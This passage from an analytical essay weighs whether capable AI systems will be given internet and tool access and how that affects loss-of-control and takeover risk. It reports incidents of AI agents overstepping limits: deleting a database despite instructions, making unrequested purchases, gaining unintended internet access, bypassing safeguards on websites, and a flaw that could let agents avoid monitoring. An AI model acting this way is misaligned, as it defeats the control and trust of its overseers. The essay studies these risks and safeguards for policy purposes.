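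Developers can also build an agent without giving it access to the outside world. Many of the choices on Gwern's list, such as concentrating on one part of an image or choosing the next example to learn from, happen inside the computation or during training, so a model could make them without a network connection. Only some, such as consulting large databases or the internet, involve anything outside. The argument about intelligence is therefore a good reason to build agents but a weaker reason to put them online. The economic argument does support access, because a shop that wants its chairs delivered needs a system that can place the order.

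Karnofsky's default picture was wrong about what companies would build, since AI agents now do a good deal of work, including at the companies that develop them. His point about design has held up better, because a developer can still remove the program that carries out a language model's actions, or make it wait for approval. However, a developer can add that program just as easily.

### The state of vulnerability

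Stix and colleagues think these pressures will probably lead society to a "state of vulnerability" eventually. In this state, an AI system has enough capability to cause loss of control and either has the access it needs or could get it by itself, so only a trigger is missing.

People can create the state of vulnerability by putting an advanced system in charge of something critical, because they misjudge it, accept the risk in return for what it can do, or fear falling behind. The system can also get round its restrictions and obtain resources that nobody meant it to have. Stix and colleagues think that even if developers are careful at first, the prospect of economic gain will lead them to grant more affordances and permissions over time.

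Small failures may not stop companies from giving AI systems wide access. The playbook mentions an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues class both as "deviations", events that cause some harm but are relatively easy to contain. A company that has seen only deviations could reasonably decide that the benefits of wide access outweigh the harm, but it would still know very little about what a much more capable system might do with the same access.

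Misalignment could trigger a loss of control, but so could what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, an unexpected fault in a system whose goals are fine. They argue that nobody can rule out pure malfunctions in advance, so loss of control would remain possible even if researchers solved alignment. The risk also changes whenever the system or its surroundings change. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that society is very unlikely to keep deploying systems without ever losing control.

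Whether that follows depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of disaster is r in each period, the chance of at least one disaster in n periods is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At a constant annual risk of 1 per cent, the cumulative risk reaches 63 per cent after a century and keeps rising towards certainty. But if better safeguards halved the annual risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total would always stay below 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues recommend something similar when they propose keeping loss of control "suspended" through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. They expect this to be difficult, but they don't show that it must fail.

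The playbook also uses "loss of control" to cover much more than takeover. Of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues plotted from the literature, eight were disasters that people could eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. A society could therefore be in a state of vulnerability even if no system were close to seizing power.

The playbook advises people to grant as little access as possible, but predicts that they will grant a lot. The two are consistent, just as a doctor can expect a patient to keep smoking and still advise him to stop. The doctor would be making a mistake only if he dropped the advice because of that expectation.

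### Access inside AI companies

An agent may be able to do more harm with access to its developer's own code and computers than with access to the public internet. On the internet, it starts with no special access and has to find money, computing power and a way past other organisations' defences. Inside the developer, it may already have a login that other systems accept and access to some of the world's most powerful computers. It may also work on the code that trains later models or on the software that monitors agents, so a harmful change could affect systems that don't exist yet. Disconnecting the developer from the internet would not remove this internal access.

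AI companies have strong reasons to give capable systems access to the internet and tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them, and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent can't launch a training run without some access to the machines that do the training.

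OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The median researcher's use of the agents would have cost $2,400 a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September.

Nobody had to give up any colleagues, and people may answer hypothetical questions carelessly. OpenAI also sells these agents, so it has an interest in showing that they are valuable. But even if the true figure were a quarter of the one reported, taking the agents away would be like losing a tenth of the staff. A company would need a serious reason to do that, and would probably look for a less disruptive precaution first.

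OpenAI seems to have given its models such access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, summarises a policy note that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. Once a model is in use inside the company, staff can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this stage and says it then relies more on alignment, safeguards in the surrounding system and real-time monitoring. It has also built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. Somebody has to notice the problem before giving that instruction, and the harm a model could do in those 35 seconds depends on what it is connected to.

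Outside reviewers have begun to test such safeguards. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

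### Access withdrawn in 2026

Access is not certain, because developers can take it away when it causes trouble, as two leading ones did in 2026. In August, OpenAI said that immediately after the breach at Hugging Face, it had paused frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said that meeting its new standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research".

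On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI hadn't intended. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to test its defences, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

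The models in training now work with a stored version of the web instead of the live internet, as Kitson reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). A model can presumably read a stored page about train times and learn from it, but it can't buy a ticket, and nothing it types reaches anyone outside. It loses fresh information and practice on live websites but keeps most of what it could learn by reading.

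Anthropic made a similar decision in the same month. After a review found that its Claude models had sometimes broken rules on real websites, the company restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic said the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact, so it took a fairly burdensome precaution before any serious harm had occurred.

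These decisions are evidence against treating developers as independent. Two developers cut back the same kind of access within weeks of each other after similar problems, much as one would expect if conditions had turned from permissive to strict. But each company was responding to its own incidents, and two cases can't establish a pattern.

The new limits are weaker evidence against the forecast that capable systems will eventually have access, because they apply to training and evaluation, where no customer is waiting for a result. OpenAI's staff can still connect a model to the wider internet afterwards. This resembles the division between lab and deployment in Cotra's story about Alex. A model that has never used the live internet in training will first use it after people have started to rely on the model.

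In 2026, some environments that developers meant to isolate were misconfigured, so models had more access than the developers intended. Estimates of access based on companies' stated policies will therefore tend to be too low.

The EU's Code of Practice also treats access as something that can vary, since it requires providers to consider affordances as a source of risk. A provider can't do this properly if it takes wide access as given, because part of the access it has to assess is its own choice.

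### Forecasting access and deciding whether to grant it

If companies carry on as they are, forecasters can reasonably assume that most highly capable systems will have wide access once they are in use. Companies have a strong economic reason to provide it, and OpenAI resumed connecting its models inside the company even after two serious incidents. Forecasters should assume that wide access is less common among systems in training, and perhaps among any that their developers consider unusually dangerous.

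People who design safeguards can assume that an AI system will have access even if they think it unlikely, just as an engineer planning a building's fire exits assumes there will be a fire. But that assumption doesn't justify connecting a powerful system, any more than planning for a fire justifies storing petrol in the basement. A developer that connects a system because "capable systems will have access" is reasoning in a circle, since the developer is the one deciding whether that system will have access.

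A developer's refusal can lower the risk of a takeover even if, as the developer might object, a rival will grant access anyway. In the example with ten independent developers, if one definitely refuses, the chance that anybody grants access falls only from 97 to 96 per cent. But that is the right comparison only if one connected system is as dangerous as ten. If each connected system instead adds its own 1 per cent chance of a takeover, the total risk from the ten developers is about 3 per cent, and one refusal lowers it by a tenth, to about 2.7 per cent.

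A regulator can't give the same reply, because its rules apply to every developer. If a rule cut each developer's chance of granting access from 30 to 3 per cent, the chance that at least one granted it would fall from 97 to 26 per cent, assuming they still decided independently. The forecast that access is nearly certain therefore holds only without such a rule.

Expecting capable AI systems to have access can also make that outcome more likely. A company that expects its rivals to connect their systems has more reason to connect its own, and its rivals may reason the same way. All of them could end up granting access that each would have preferred to withhold if the others had done the same. Requiring companies to disclose what access they give their most capable systems would make this less likely, because they would no longer have to act on fears about what their rivals were doing.
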